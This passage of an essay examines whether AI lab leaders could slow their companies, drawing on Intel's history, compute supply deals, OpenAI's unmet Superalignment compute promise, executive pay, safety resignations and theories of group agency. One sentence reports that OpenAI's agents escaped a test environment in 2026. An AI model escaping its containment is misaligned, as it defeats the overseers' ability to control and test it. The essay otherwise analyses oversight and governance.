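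It is not clear how far the disk-drive story applies elsewhere. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, researchers have run few quantitative tests of the broader theory that Christensen built on it, and the published ones do not confirm it but suggest that most managers respond effectively to this kind of threat. Christensen replied that statistical measures were too blunt to capture what case studies show. Seagate recovered well enough to buy Conner in 1996. Its customers delayed a decision by about three years, a long time in that industry, but did not prevent it.

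### How Intel left the memory business

Intel's leaders discovered in 1985 that their company had already changed its main business without them. Intel was founded in 1968 to make memory chips, and in 1970 it launched the first successful dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is working on. The microprocessor, which does a computer's calculations, began as a side project. Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, ordered a set of chips, and an Intel engineer saw that one general-purpose chip could replace many specialised ones.

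Japanese companies then learned to make memory more cheaply and with fewer defects. Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from more than 80% in the 1970s to 2% or 3% by 1984, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*. But people inside and outside the company still thought of Intel as a memory company, according to Commoncog's retelling of Andy Grove's account. Grove was then Intel's president, and Gordon Moore was its chief executive.

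Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who later taught with Grove, worked out how Intel's production had moved from memory chips to microprocessors. Intel makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and when its factories were full it gave capacity to whichever product earned the highest profit margin per wafer. Suppose a wafer of memory chips earned $200 and a wafer of microprocessors $800. A production planner deciding how to use the next wafer would choose microprocessors, and would do the same the next month. After a few years Intel would hardly be making memory, though no planner had decided to leave the business.

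By about 1982 Intel was earning more from microprocessors and related chips than from memory. Its top managers took another three years to accept what this meant. According to Stanford GSB (1996), the earliest hints came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had derided them.

In mid-1985, according to Innosight, a consultancy that Christensen co-founded, Grove asked Moore what they would do with Intel if they had just acquired it. Moore answered that they would get out of memory. In Grove's memoir, he instead asked what a new chief executive would do if the board threw the two of them out. By the time they talked, memory brought in only 4% of Intel's sales.

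Burgelman's account is the best-known evidence that a company can change course from below. The main argument against reading too much into it, also found in Innosight's summary, is that only people at the top could complete Intel's exit from memory. Memory was still taking a third of the company's research spending. The margin rule applied to factory space but not to research, where the memory engineers were strong because they had developed Intel's most advanced production methods. Intel also had not told its customers or investors that it was leaving the business. Even the top executives moved slowly. Grove recalled that he let one manager persuade him to continue research on a memory product that neither of them planned to sell.

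Management was also responsible for the rule. Intel's leaders had accepted a system that favoured high margins, and they could presumably have reserved a factory for memory if they had wanted to. By the definition of control used here, they may have controlled the outcome all along without noticing it. Intel's exit therefore shows that a company can change substantially without an order from its leaders, but not that it can resist one, because the order Grove and Moore eventually gave favoured the same business that the margins did.

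Grove had much more obvious control after that. He stopped licensing Intel's new microprocessors to other manufacturers, which made computer companies dependent on Intel, and until 1998 he kept almost everyone working on chips for personal computers. He also spent about $750 million on video conferencing, and it failed. Video calls needed fast telephone lines, and Grove could not direct the telephone companies that controlled them the way he could direct Intel's engineers.

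### Who supplies the AI labs

AI labs depend on computing more than any other resource. It is their largest expense, and they cannot train or run a model without it. Few companies can supply enough of it, and several of those have also invested in the labs they supply. The table shows the main arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic had made by February 2026, though such figures go out of date within months.

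| Supplier | What it provides to OpenAI | What it provides to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion of computing; holds about 27% of the shares | $30 billion of computing; up to $5 billion of investment |
| Amazon | $38 billion of computing under a 2025 contract; up to $50 billion of investment | Computing and specialised chips; $8 billion of investment |
| Nvidia | Chips; $30 billion of investment | Chips; up to $10 billion of investment |
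| Google | Some computing | Up to a million specialised chips; more than $3 billion of investment |
| Oracle | About $300 billion of computing | No comparable contract |

OpenAI had promised to spend far more than it earned. In November 2025 Altman said that its revenue would reach a yearly rate of more than $20 billion by the end of the year, and that it had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that would be $175 billion a year, more than eight times its revenue. Investors have to cover the difference until sales catch up. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese company SoftBank. The same month, the press reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, so the $1.4 trillion commitment was perhaps less binding than it sounded.

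Anthropic was smaller but in a similar position. It raised $30 billion in February 2026, when its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, mostly from business customers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers depend less on outside investors because advertising revenue funds their work. Their leaders have to persuade their superiors to fund them instead.

Both companies now get their computing from several suppliers, as Pfeffer and Salancik would expect. OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone until January 2025 and has since signed contracts with several of Microsoft's competitors. Anthropic trains its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so no single supplier could easily shut it down. The labs have both looked for new partners and strengthened ties with their existing suppliers. Research described by Wry and colleagues suggests that companies do the first when they alone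 face a shortage and the second when the shortage affects the whole industry.

A young company that takes outside money can also lose some of its independence. Wry and colleagues cite a study of new ventures that took money from established corporations and so risked losing their inventions to them. Microsoft's investment gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, and under an October 2025 agreement those rights last until 2032. If OpenAI stopped work on its models, Microsoft could continue with the technology it already had.

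Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI, also depends on its customer. It has to build data centres before OpenAI can use them, and it would suffer badly if OpenAI could not pay. This dependence gives Altman some bargaining power, just as General Motors had power over Fisher Body because of its orders. It also gives Oracle a strong reason to oppose a slowdown that might reduce OpenAI's payments.

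A lab could slow down without breaking these contracts, though. The chips that train new models can also run existing ones for customers, and a cloud company earns the same fee either way. If demand for the existing models were strong enough, a lab could halt its largest training runs for some months and keep most of its chips busy. But it would risk losing customers and investment. A business that pays for the best model can often switch to a rival's with little effort, and investors who expected rapid growth may not put in more money. A lab that covers its costs from sales could therefore pause for longer than one that needs a new funding round every year.

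Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to the story of AI's growth, and that a record third of Americans' wealth is in those same shares. That gives many Americans a stake in what Altman and Amodei do but little power over them, because people who hold technology shares through a pension fund supply nothing that either lab relies on. Amazon and Google have more power because they supply resources the labs rely on and can decide whether to supply more.

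A leader with several powerful backers may also have more freedom than a leader with only one. Wry and colleagues describe research on Israeli managers which found that companies facing conflicting pressures could sometimes satisfy one group in a way that eased another's demands. For example, an AI lab might slow its releases to please cautious corporate customers, then cite their orders when investors complained. This would work only if those customers preferred caution to a more capable model.

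### The promise of 20%

Computing power plays the role inside an AI lab that factory space played at Intel. Each team needs chips for its experiments, there are never enough, and a team without them can do little beyond planning. The best-documented example of what can happen when chips are short is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people.

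OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both men had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount.

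The team got its chips from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for what the company called flex computing, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who decided on them. The team of about 25 published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to one of the six, the team had to give up more ambitious ideas.

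OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him for his work and said that the company had to keep raising its safety efforts to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing the models then in development than on theories about future ones, and did not say whether the company had kept its promise.

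The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last. Much later, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reported that a *New Yorker* investigation had found that the team received 1% or 2% of the company's computing. That figure may not be comparable with the promised 20%, so it doesn't by itself prove a breach. The promise referred to a fixed amount, the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its capacity had tripled since then, 5% of the old amount would be less than 2% of the new one. Still, the six people who spoke to Kahn agreed that the team had received far too little, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year into the four-year commitment.

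Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company cancel former employees' shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that clause and that OpenAI had never used it. Some of the sources may also have resented the loss of their team. But their accounts agree on the main point, and Leike had made a similar complaint about chips under his own name.

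As with Seagate's small drive, no customer was waiting for the team's results. Product teams could point to users and revenue, whereas delaying a paper on superintelligence would not lose the company any subscribers. The episode also fits Pfeffer and Salancik's view of power inside organisations. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and he stopped working at OpenAI after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after that, though another said it had existed from the beginning.

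The episode's implications for Altman's control are less clear. The senior executives who turned down the requests reported to him directly or through one other person, so this was not a case of middle managers defying him. He may have wanted the team to have its 20% and failed to notice that it did not, or he may have known and preferred to use the chips for products. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because there is no record of him ordering his executives to hand over the chips and being refused.

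A leader who wanted part of her lab's computing to go to something unprofitable would have to protect it from the quarterly budget. According to Innosight's summary, Bower and Gilbert advise top executives to sometimes create a separate arrangement that bypasses the usual process. At an AI lab, that could mean giving a safety team its own chips under a contract that the product teams cannot reopen. A team that was publicly promised a percentage of computing, with no agreed way to calculate it, had to make its case again every three months.

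## How pay, careers and selection shape what leaders want

Boards, routines and suppliers can frustrate an AI lab leader's attempt to slow the lab down. But such attempts may be rare because the people who would make them seldom end up leading a lab.

The selection argument explains how this could happen. People who start labs expect to win. Investors give the most money to the most ambitious founders, and boards replace leaders whose companies fall behind. Employees who think the work is too dangerous resign, so they are not there when the company needs a new leader. If all this is true, whoever runs a leading lab will probably want to keep going, even if nobody chose her for that reason.

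Several weak selection steps could together leave few candidates who would be willing to halt a lab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the people who might lead a lab would be willing to halt it, and that they are half as likely as the others to pass each step. After four steps, the ratio of willing to unwilling candidates falls from 1:1 to 1:16, so about 6% of those remaining would be willing to halt the lab. If one of the steps had no effect, the figure would be about 11%.

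### Who starts a lab, and who pays for it

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI because of disagreements over safety and founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Their reason for leaving suggests that they didn't only want to win, but anyone at OpenAI who shared their worries and thought another lab would make the race worse had no reason to join them. In November 2023 Amodei also turned down a proposal to merge with OpenAI, which would have left one fewer competitor.

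Founding a lab seems to select for people who are confident that the world is better off with their own lab in the lead. A founder can be confident of this and still be very worried about AI. In practice, this confidence leads to much the same conduct as ambition, because a lab that falls far behind has little influence on how others build AI. According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could "close the loop", meaning use AI to build better AI.

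Founders who talk about danger have not put investors off. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, although it had warned buyers in its filing that it might give up profitable opportunities. Zvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so buyers may not have expected the warning to matter much.

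But investors will fund only so much ambition. OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as doubts grew about spending on AI infrastructure. Some investors might therefore welcome a lab that spent less on training, for reasons unrelated to safety. But the $1.25 trillion valuation was still 47% above the one in March, so investors had not turned against growth.

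### What happens to leaders who fall behind

Companies rarely announce that they have fired a chief executive. In August 2024 Starbucks said that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down" after 17 months in which its shares lost more than 20%. A day later, it described his exit in a regulatory filing as a termination without cause. Researchers used to classify departures as forced or voluntary using clues such as the leader's age, and counted about 20% as forced. They usually treated people over 60 as having retired, however bad their results were.

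Jenter and Lewellen (2020) avoid this sorting in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*. They call a departure performance-induced if the leader would have stayed had the company done well. Some leaders leave even the best-performing companies because they retire, fall ill or take another job, and Jenter and Lewellen assume such departures are equally common at all levels of performance. If *O* is the yearly departure rate at the best performers and *T* is the rate at some lower level, the performance-induced rate at that level is (*T* − *O*)/(1 − *O*).

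Suppose 10% of chief executives at the best-performing companies leave each year, and 19% at the worst. The performance-induced rate at the worst companies is then 0.09/0.90, or 10%. Subtraction would give only 9%, because it misses leaders who would have lost their jobs over their results but were going to retire that year anyway.

By this method, poor performance explains between 38% and 55% of all departures. Long service gave leaders little protection. The rate of performance-induced departures was 7.0% in a leader's second year and still 5.3% after 17 years or more. Jenter and Lewellen also found a high rate among founders, whom scholars usually consider hard to remove. Boards reacted to performance over the last three or four years and ignored earlier results.

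The method can't establish that bad results caused any particular departure. If a chief executive loses interest in her job, runs the company badly and then retires early, her departure would count as performance-induced even if nobody minded the results.

Jenter and Lewellen measured performance by comparing a company's shareholder returns with those of its industry. On that measure, a lab would fall behind if it slowed down alone, but not if the other labs slowed down too. A joint slowdown might therefore look safe for the leaders who agreed to it, provided that boards don't hold industry-wide troubles against them.

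Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, found that boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives when their whole industry does badly. In a sample of 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009, a fall in the industry's performance from the top tenth to the bottom tenth doubled the probability of dismissal. An earlier version of the paper notes that boards in the 1970s and 1980s had seemed to disregard this kind of bad luck. *Luck and CEO Turnover* rejects the idea that boards punish leaders for bad luck, and concludes that boards do compare leaders with their industry when they judge them by share prices. Even if that is right, a joint slowdown would not be bad luck, because the leader would have agreed to it and her board could fairly blame her for the consequences.

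Forced exits have become more common, by one count. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) puts them at 39.8% of chief executive departures from the 3,000 largest listed American companies in 2025, compared with 41.6% in 2024 and 18.7% in 2017. The firm scores each departure from 0 to 10 on signs such as short notice, a missing explanation and a weak share price, and counts 8 or more as forced. Since a weak share price raises the score, these figures cannot show how often boards punish weak results.

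Other recent figures suggest that results mattered less than usual to whether chief executives kept their jobs in 2025. According to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025), 14% of large American companies in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns changed their chief executive, against 12% of the rest. O’Kelley and Combe, in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, counted 101 departures at the world's largest listed companies in the first half of 2026, the fewest in any first half since their records began nine years ago.

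There is thus fairly good evidence that boards of ordinary companies replace leaders who fall behind, but boards have had little chance to do so at the AI labs. Musk and Zuckerberg control the votes that could remove them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 over trust, not results. The German article *OpenAI-Aktie* reports that he wrote to his staff in July 2026 that they had not had their best twelve months and that this was largely his own fault. By then investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI, but Altman kept his job. Fear of dismissal may influence these leaders, but boards have not selected them by dismissing leaders with poor results.

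### What the shares are worth

Even a leader who is in no danger of being fired may want growth because of how her company pays her. AI labs pay partly in options and restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price set now, so it becomes valuable only if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share later, usually on the condition that she still works at the company. An award vests when the employee has earned the right to keep it.

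Amodei's salary in 2025 was $654,167, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also gave him 1,717,000 stock units and 992,500 options to buy shares at $2.38 each, which it valued at about $13.3 million in total. At the $83 share price when Anthropic listed (Anthropic, 2026), the awards were worth about $220 million.

Even that is small compared with the shares Amodei already had. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owned about 240 million shares and sold 3,378,378 of them in the offering, Financial Express reported, so each kept more than 98%. A 1% fall in the share price now reduces the value of Amodei's shares by almost $200 million, about 280 times his yearly salary.

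Employees also have a lot at stake. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees have combined holdings of $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of $44 million each. If the total includes the founders, the average for everyone else is about $17 million, and recent recruits presumably have much less.

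Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the labs have arranged sales for their employees. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* describes such sales as an important tactic in the competition for AI staff. OpenAI bought the shares itself in its latest sale, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

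| Lab and date | What employees could sell | Valuation of the company | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion of shares | $157 billion | Outside investors |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion of shares | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Up to $6 billion of shares | About $350 billion | Outside investors |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion of shares | $852 billion | OpenAI |
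| Anthropic, November 2026 | 10% of each employee's shares on the first day of trading | About $1.5 trillion | The public |

Anthropic's staff can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must commit in advance to the number of shares they will sell, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days. The rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but they also keep much of the staff's wealth in the company for longer.

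Unsold shares give employees a reason to oppose a halt, but an employee who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign or to risk her job by arguing with her managers. Share sales may therefore make staff less financially dependent on the company's valuation, even as a rising valuation makes their remaining shares worth more.

At Anthropic, staff also have some formal power to protect their interests. According to Zvi's reading of the filing, they and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

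### Staff who press for caution, and staff who leave

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, argues that people who care about the future of AI should focus less on chief executives and more on researchers. An AI specialist told the essayist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. A lab can't easily replace such people, so it has to listen to them. They have opposed military contracts, asked regulators to investigate their own employer and pushed executives to create oversight bodies. The essay suggests that they could go further and demand a seat on the board, or a council that management must consult.

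The same scarcity lets employees move to a rival. Jan Leike, who complained publicly about safety at OpenAI, went to Anthropic. Researchers who dislike a slowdown could likewise leave for a company that isn't slowing down, and OpenAI's staff won Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave together. The essay assumes that employees care more than their leaders about the risks and less about the share price, which is harder to believe when those employees hold $232 billion in shares. Many AI employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, but a policy expert who had spoken to many of them told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later, not an immediate pause.

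Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts that drew more than 100 million views, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* describes his main worry as AI that can improve itself without human help.

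Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but expected that it might, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

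Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. Giving them up makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios points out that researchers who earlier resigned from other labs over safety, particularly Google, had presumably waited for their shares to vest.

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. He stayed at the company but publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, also stayed. He backed some of Coxon's claims, according to Fortune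 (2026).

Hubinger seems to be about as afraid of AI as Coxon, which counts against the selection argument's assumption that the most fearful people leave. They apparently disagree about whether working at a lab makes things better or worse. If that is typical, people who object to taking part in the race resign, while people who fear AI but think their own lab should stay in the race remain. Those who remain may work hard on safety without ever asking their chief executive to stop.

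A lab may become less cautious when such people leave, depending partly on who replaces them. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are cautious and ten of those resign. If only three of the ten replacements are cautious, the number falls to 23, but if all ten are, it stays at 30. The Brookings essay suggests that replacements often have similar ideas to the people who left, but offers no data.

OpenAI's record can support either view. Most of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's shortage of chips got worse after Ilya Sutskever stopped working there, which suggests losing one senior person can matter more than losing several junior ones. But Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote two days before Coxon resigned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's exit as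 at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading labs since 2023. If the earlier exits had permanently removed the cautious people, fewer of them should have been left to protest.

People who leave one lab for another also take their caution with them. Amodei's departure may have made OpenAI less careful, but it also led to the founding of Anthropic, which is both another competitor in the race and a company with more safety researchers. The effect of his departure on the industry is therefore much harder to judge. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, and that kind of exit fits the selection argument most clearly.

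### Leaders who could afford to stop

Some founders are so rich that money may not influence them much. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, as Mint's *Anthropic’s Wall Street debut* reports. At the listing price, each would keep roughly $4 billion. If the share price halved, Amodei would still have about $2 billion, and it is hard to believe that he would risk a catastrophe to prevent that loss. But the pledge also gives him an unselfish reason to care about the share price, because the same fall would cost the causes he supports about $8 billion.

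Other founders are unusually secure in their positions. In a comment on Zvi (2025), *AI #132 Part 2*, Radford Neal argued that it may be comparatively good news that Zuckerberg controls Meta and Musk controls xAI. He reasoned that neither man wants to die, so either could decide to stop in an emergency, whereas in a bureaucracy there may be no individual who can change the decision. This is a fair point about their power, but they might not use it that way. They would first have to recognise the emergency, and people who build companies on that scale are probably more comfortable with risk than most.

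Labs have sometimes refused business at a real cost, and OpenAI paused part of its development after its agents escaped a test environment in 2026. All four leaders Grace named have endorsed a slower pace. But according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, AI executives increasingly believe they cannot safely slow down on their own. Zvi found a similar position in Anthropic's filing, which treats pacing as a matter for the whole industry.

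This does not fit well with the simplest selection argument, which predicts that leaders will not want to slow down at all. A weaker version would predict that leaders are willing to slow down only if they lose no ground. Their statements fit that version, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a rival would overtake any lab that stopped, whoever was in charge.

Labs' responses to rules that would also bind their rivals are better evidence of what their leaders want than the leaders' own statements, because competition is a weaker excuse for opposing such rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A leader who wanted outside help to slow down would have good reason to support some version of those rules, although requiring audits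 is not the same as requiring a slowdown, and a company can object in good faith to a badly written bill.

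## Whether a company is an agent in its own right

Pay and selection affect a company through what its people want. Some philosophers argue that a company can also have judgements and intentions of its own, which may differ from those of every member. They call such an organisation a group agent. If the AI labs are group agents, persuading Altman or Amodei to stop might not be enough to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic.

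### Intentions on an organisation chart

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions because it has an internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who decides what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. French imagined three executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons, such as hope of promotion. But if they vote to join, following proper procedure and company policy, then in French's view Gulf Oil itself intends to join, for reasons of its own.

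Critics answered that the official structure seldom shows how people really make decisions. OpenAI's structure let four directors dismiss Altman in 2023, but someone relying on it would not have predicted that he would be running the company again about a week later.

Another philosopher, Anthony Quinton, argued in the 1970s that talk of what groups believe is only a metaphor. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that most workers are determined to resist it. "OpenAI wants to grow" would then mean "most people at OpenAI want it to grow", and a leader who changed enough of their minds would change what the company wants.

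### Three directors and a pause

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) answers Quinton with a voting puzzle that Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Suppose the three directors of an AI lab agree that it should pause if and only if its new model is dangerous and a pause would stop the harm in time. They vote as follows.

| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Could we stop in time? | Should we pause? |
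|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board votes two to one that the model is dangerous, that there is time to stop, and that the lab should carry on. These positions are inconsistent, even though each director's own views are consistent, because different majorities support the two premises and only A accepts both.

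The board can let all three votes stand and contradict itself. It can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, in which case the lab pauses even though most directors oppose pausing. Or it can keep the vote against pausing and reject one of the premises, for example by declaring that it is too late to stop.

With three premises, a group can even commit itself to something that every member opposes. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise, so all of them oppose the sacrifice, but a majority accepts each premise. If they decide by voting on the premises, they will give up a pay rise that every worker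 wanted to keep.

Rules other than majority voting also have this defect. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when a group must judge two statements and their combination. The rule must work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, produce complete and consistent group judgements, and count all members equally. It must also decide each statement only by who accepts it, and in the same way for every statement.

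The proof is short for three directors. Under these conditions, the board's decision on a statement can depend only on how many directors accept it. The board must accept either a statement or its denial, so if it accepts statements with two supporters, it must reject those with one. But in the table, both premises have two supporters and the pause that follows from them has one. The board must therefore accept statements with one supporter and reject those with two. Now suppose one director accepts only the first premise, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. The board must accept both premises, and therefore a pause that nobody supports, so it must reject any statement that all three support. Finally, suppose all three think the model is dangerous but only one thinks there is time. Only that director supports a pause, so the board must accept the pause while denying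 the danger it depends on, which is a contradiction.

A group that wants to be consistent therefore can't always follow its members' views on each question. Pettit thinks groups with a purpose will usually choose consistency, because nobody takes a group seriously if it keeps contradicting itself. The problem also arises over time. Suppose a lab's board decides in January never to release a model that fails a certain test, approves the test in March, and sees a model fail it in June. Most of the directors may now want to release the model, but if they stick to their earlier decisions, the lab will hold it back. A company autonomous in this way could be more cautious than the people who run it.

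The puzzle answers Quinton, but it gives little support to the idea that companies escape their leaders' control. The chair of the meeting in the table can get a pause by putting the premises to a vote, or avoid one by holding a vote only on the pause itself. The directors can also vote tactically, which anyone who treats the board as a single mind will miss. If B knows that the chair will work out the answer from the votes on the premises, he can prevent a pause by voting that the model is safe, though he thinks it is dangerous.

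*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests empirically whether the dilemma commits social scientists to the view that groups have minds. It finds no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, only a hint that people expect less consistency from a voting system than from a person. On this reading, the dilemma helps in designing institutions but does not show that groups are a new kind of being.

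### Agency without independence

The case for group agents doesn't depend entirely on voting. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) counts something as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on those goals in light of its representations. Even a thermostat can qualify, since it registers a room's temperature, has a target and turns on the heating. List argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. For example, economists model a firm as maximising its expected profit, and Cold War theorists treated the Soviet Union as a player with goals and beliefs. If the best explanations need group agents, that is a reason to believe group agents exist, at least until someone finds better explanations.

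This argument is reasonable, but it proves little about control. A thermostat does whatever the person who turns the dial wants. Likewise, a company could be a group agent and still be entirely under its chief executive's control, if she sets its goals and the staff pursue them faithfully.

The workers in Pettit's example all have an equal vote, while most employees never vote on anything. He replies that people can also endorse a decision by staying and not objecting when they could have left or objected. His account can therefore include companies in which one person decides nearly everything, though in such a company the group's judgement may be hard to tell apart from that person's.

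### Companies without a single will

List's argument also depends on there being no good explanation of companies that does without a single agent. Organisation theorists have at least two.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things and bargain over what it will do. Some get money for their cooperation and others get promises about policy. The bargains rarely settle their disagreements. A company has separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and its managers tend to deal with them one at a time. An AI lab might delay a model in the spring after a safety scare and rush one out in the autumn because a rival is taking its customers, without anyone deciding how many sales it should give up for safety.

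Cyert and March also noticed that companies often give members of the coalition more than is needed to keep them, such as higher wages or generous research budgets. They called this surplus "organisational slack". A leader who gives an unpopular order can use it to keep people who would otherwise leave. But a slowdown uses up slack and reduces the income that could replace it.

March went further with Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). The paper describes organisations like universities, where goals are vague, nobody fully understands how the work produces its results, and people drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arise more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which ones happen to coincide. For example, a committee that meets to choose a new dean may spend the afternoon discussing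 parking.

Cohen, March and Olsen simulated such an organisation on a computer, with ten decision makers, ten choices and 20 problems. Unless the workload was light, the decision makers seldom made a choice by solving the problems attached to it. More often they made it before any problem had come up, or after the problems had moved to another choice. Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones.

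Each of these theories leads to a different prediction about what happens when a leader orders a pause that her staff dislike.

| View of the company | What determines whether the order lasts | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Group agent | Whether it fits the company's procedures and earlier commitments | Obey it if it fits, however much they dislike it, and otherwise challenge it as improper |
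| Coalition | Whether the people who dislike it can withdraw something the company needs | Bargain for exceptions or compensation, or threaten to leave |
| Garbage can | Who is paying attention as each later decision comes up | Comply in some places, forget in others, and revive the work once the leader is busy with something else |

OpenAI's record fits the coalition theory best. The board followed a valid procedure when it dismissed Altman, but staff who could take their skills elsewhere got the decision reversed. The Superalignment team apparently never received the computing power that the company had publicly promised it. A group agent of Pettit's kind should have treated that promise as binding. Pettit allows that groups sometimes live with an inconsistency, so two episodes at one company don't refute him. But the coalition theory explains both without that allowance, because the staff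 had much more to withdraw than the safety team did.

The garbage can model could also explain the missing chips, if nobody at the top was paying attention when the quarterly budgets came up. In other ways it fits an AI lab poorly. University staff may disagree about what the university is for, but most people at a lab know they are supposed to produce a better AI model.

The theory also implies that a determined leader can still have influence. Cohen and March later advised university presidents to spend time on what they cared about and to persist, since most other people's attention wanders. A chief executive who wanted only one thing and asked about it every week might get it, even in a very disorderly company.

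### Companies as slow AI

Other writers compare companies with the machines that the labs are trying to build. The science fiction writer Charles Stross argued in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a 2017 talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, that corporations are "slow AIs". He meant that people had already built artificial things that pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration. According to Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), he also thought that the technology billionaires who dread runaway AI are really afraid of their own businesses, which they control only in name.

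Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, links this to a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which it pursues at the expense of everything else. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) had made a similar comparison. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, but that people already shared the planet with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations.

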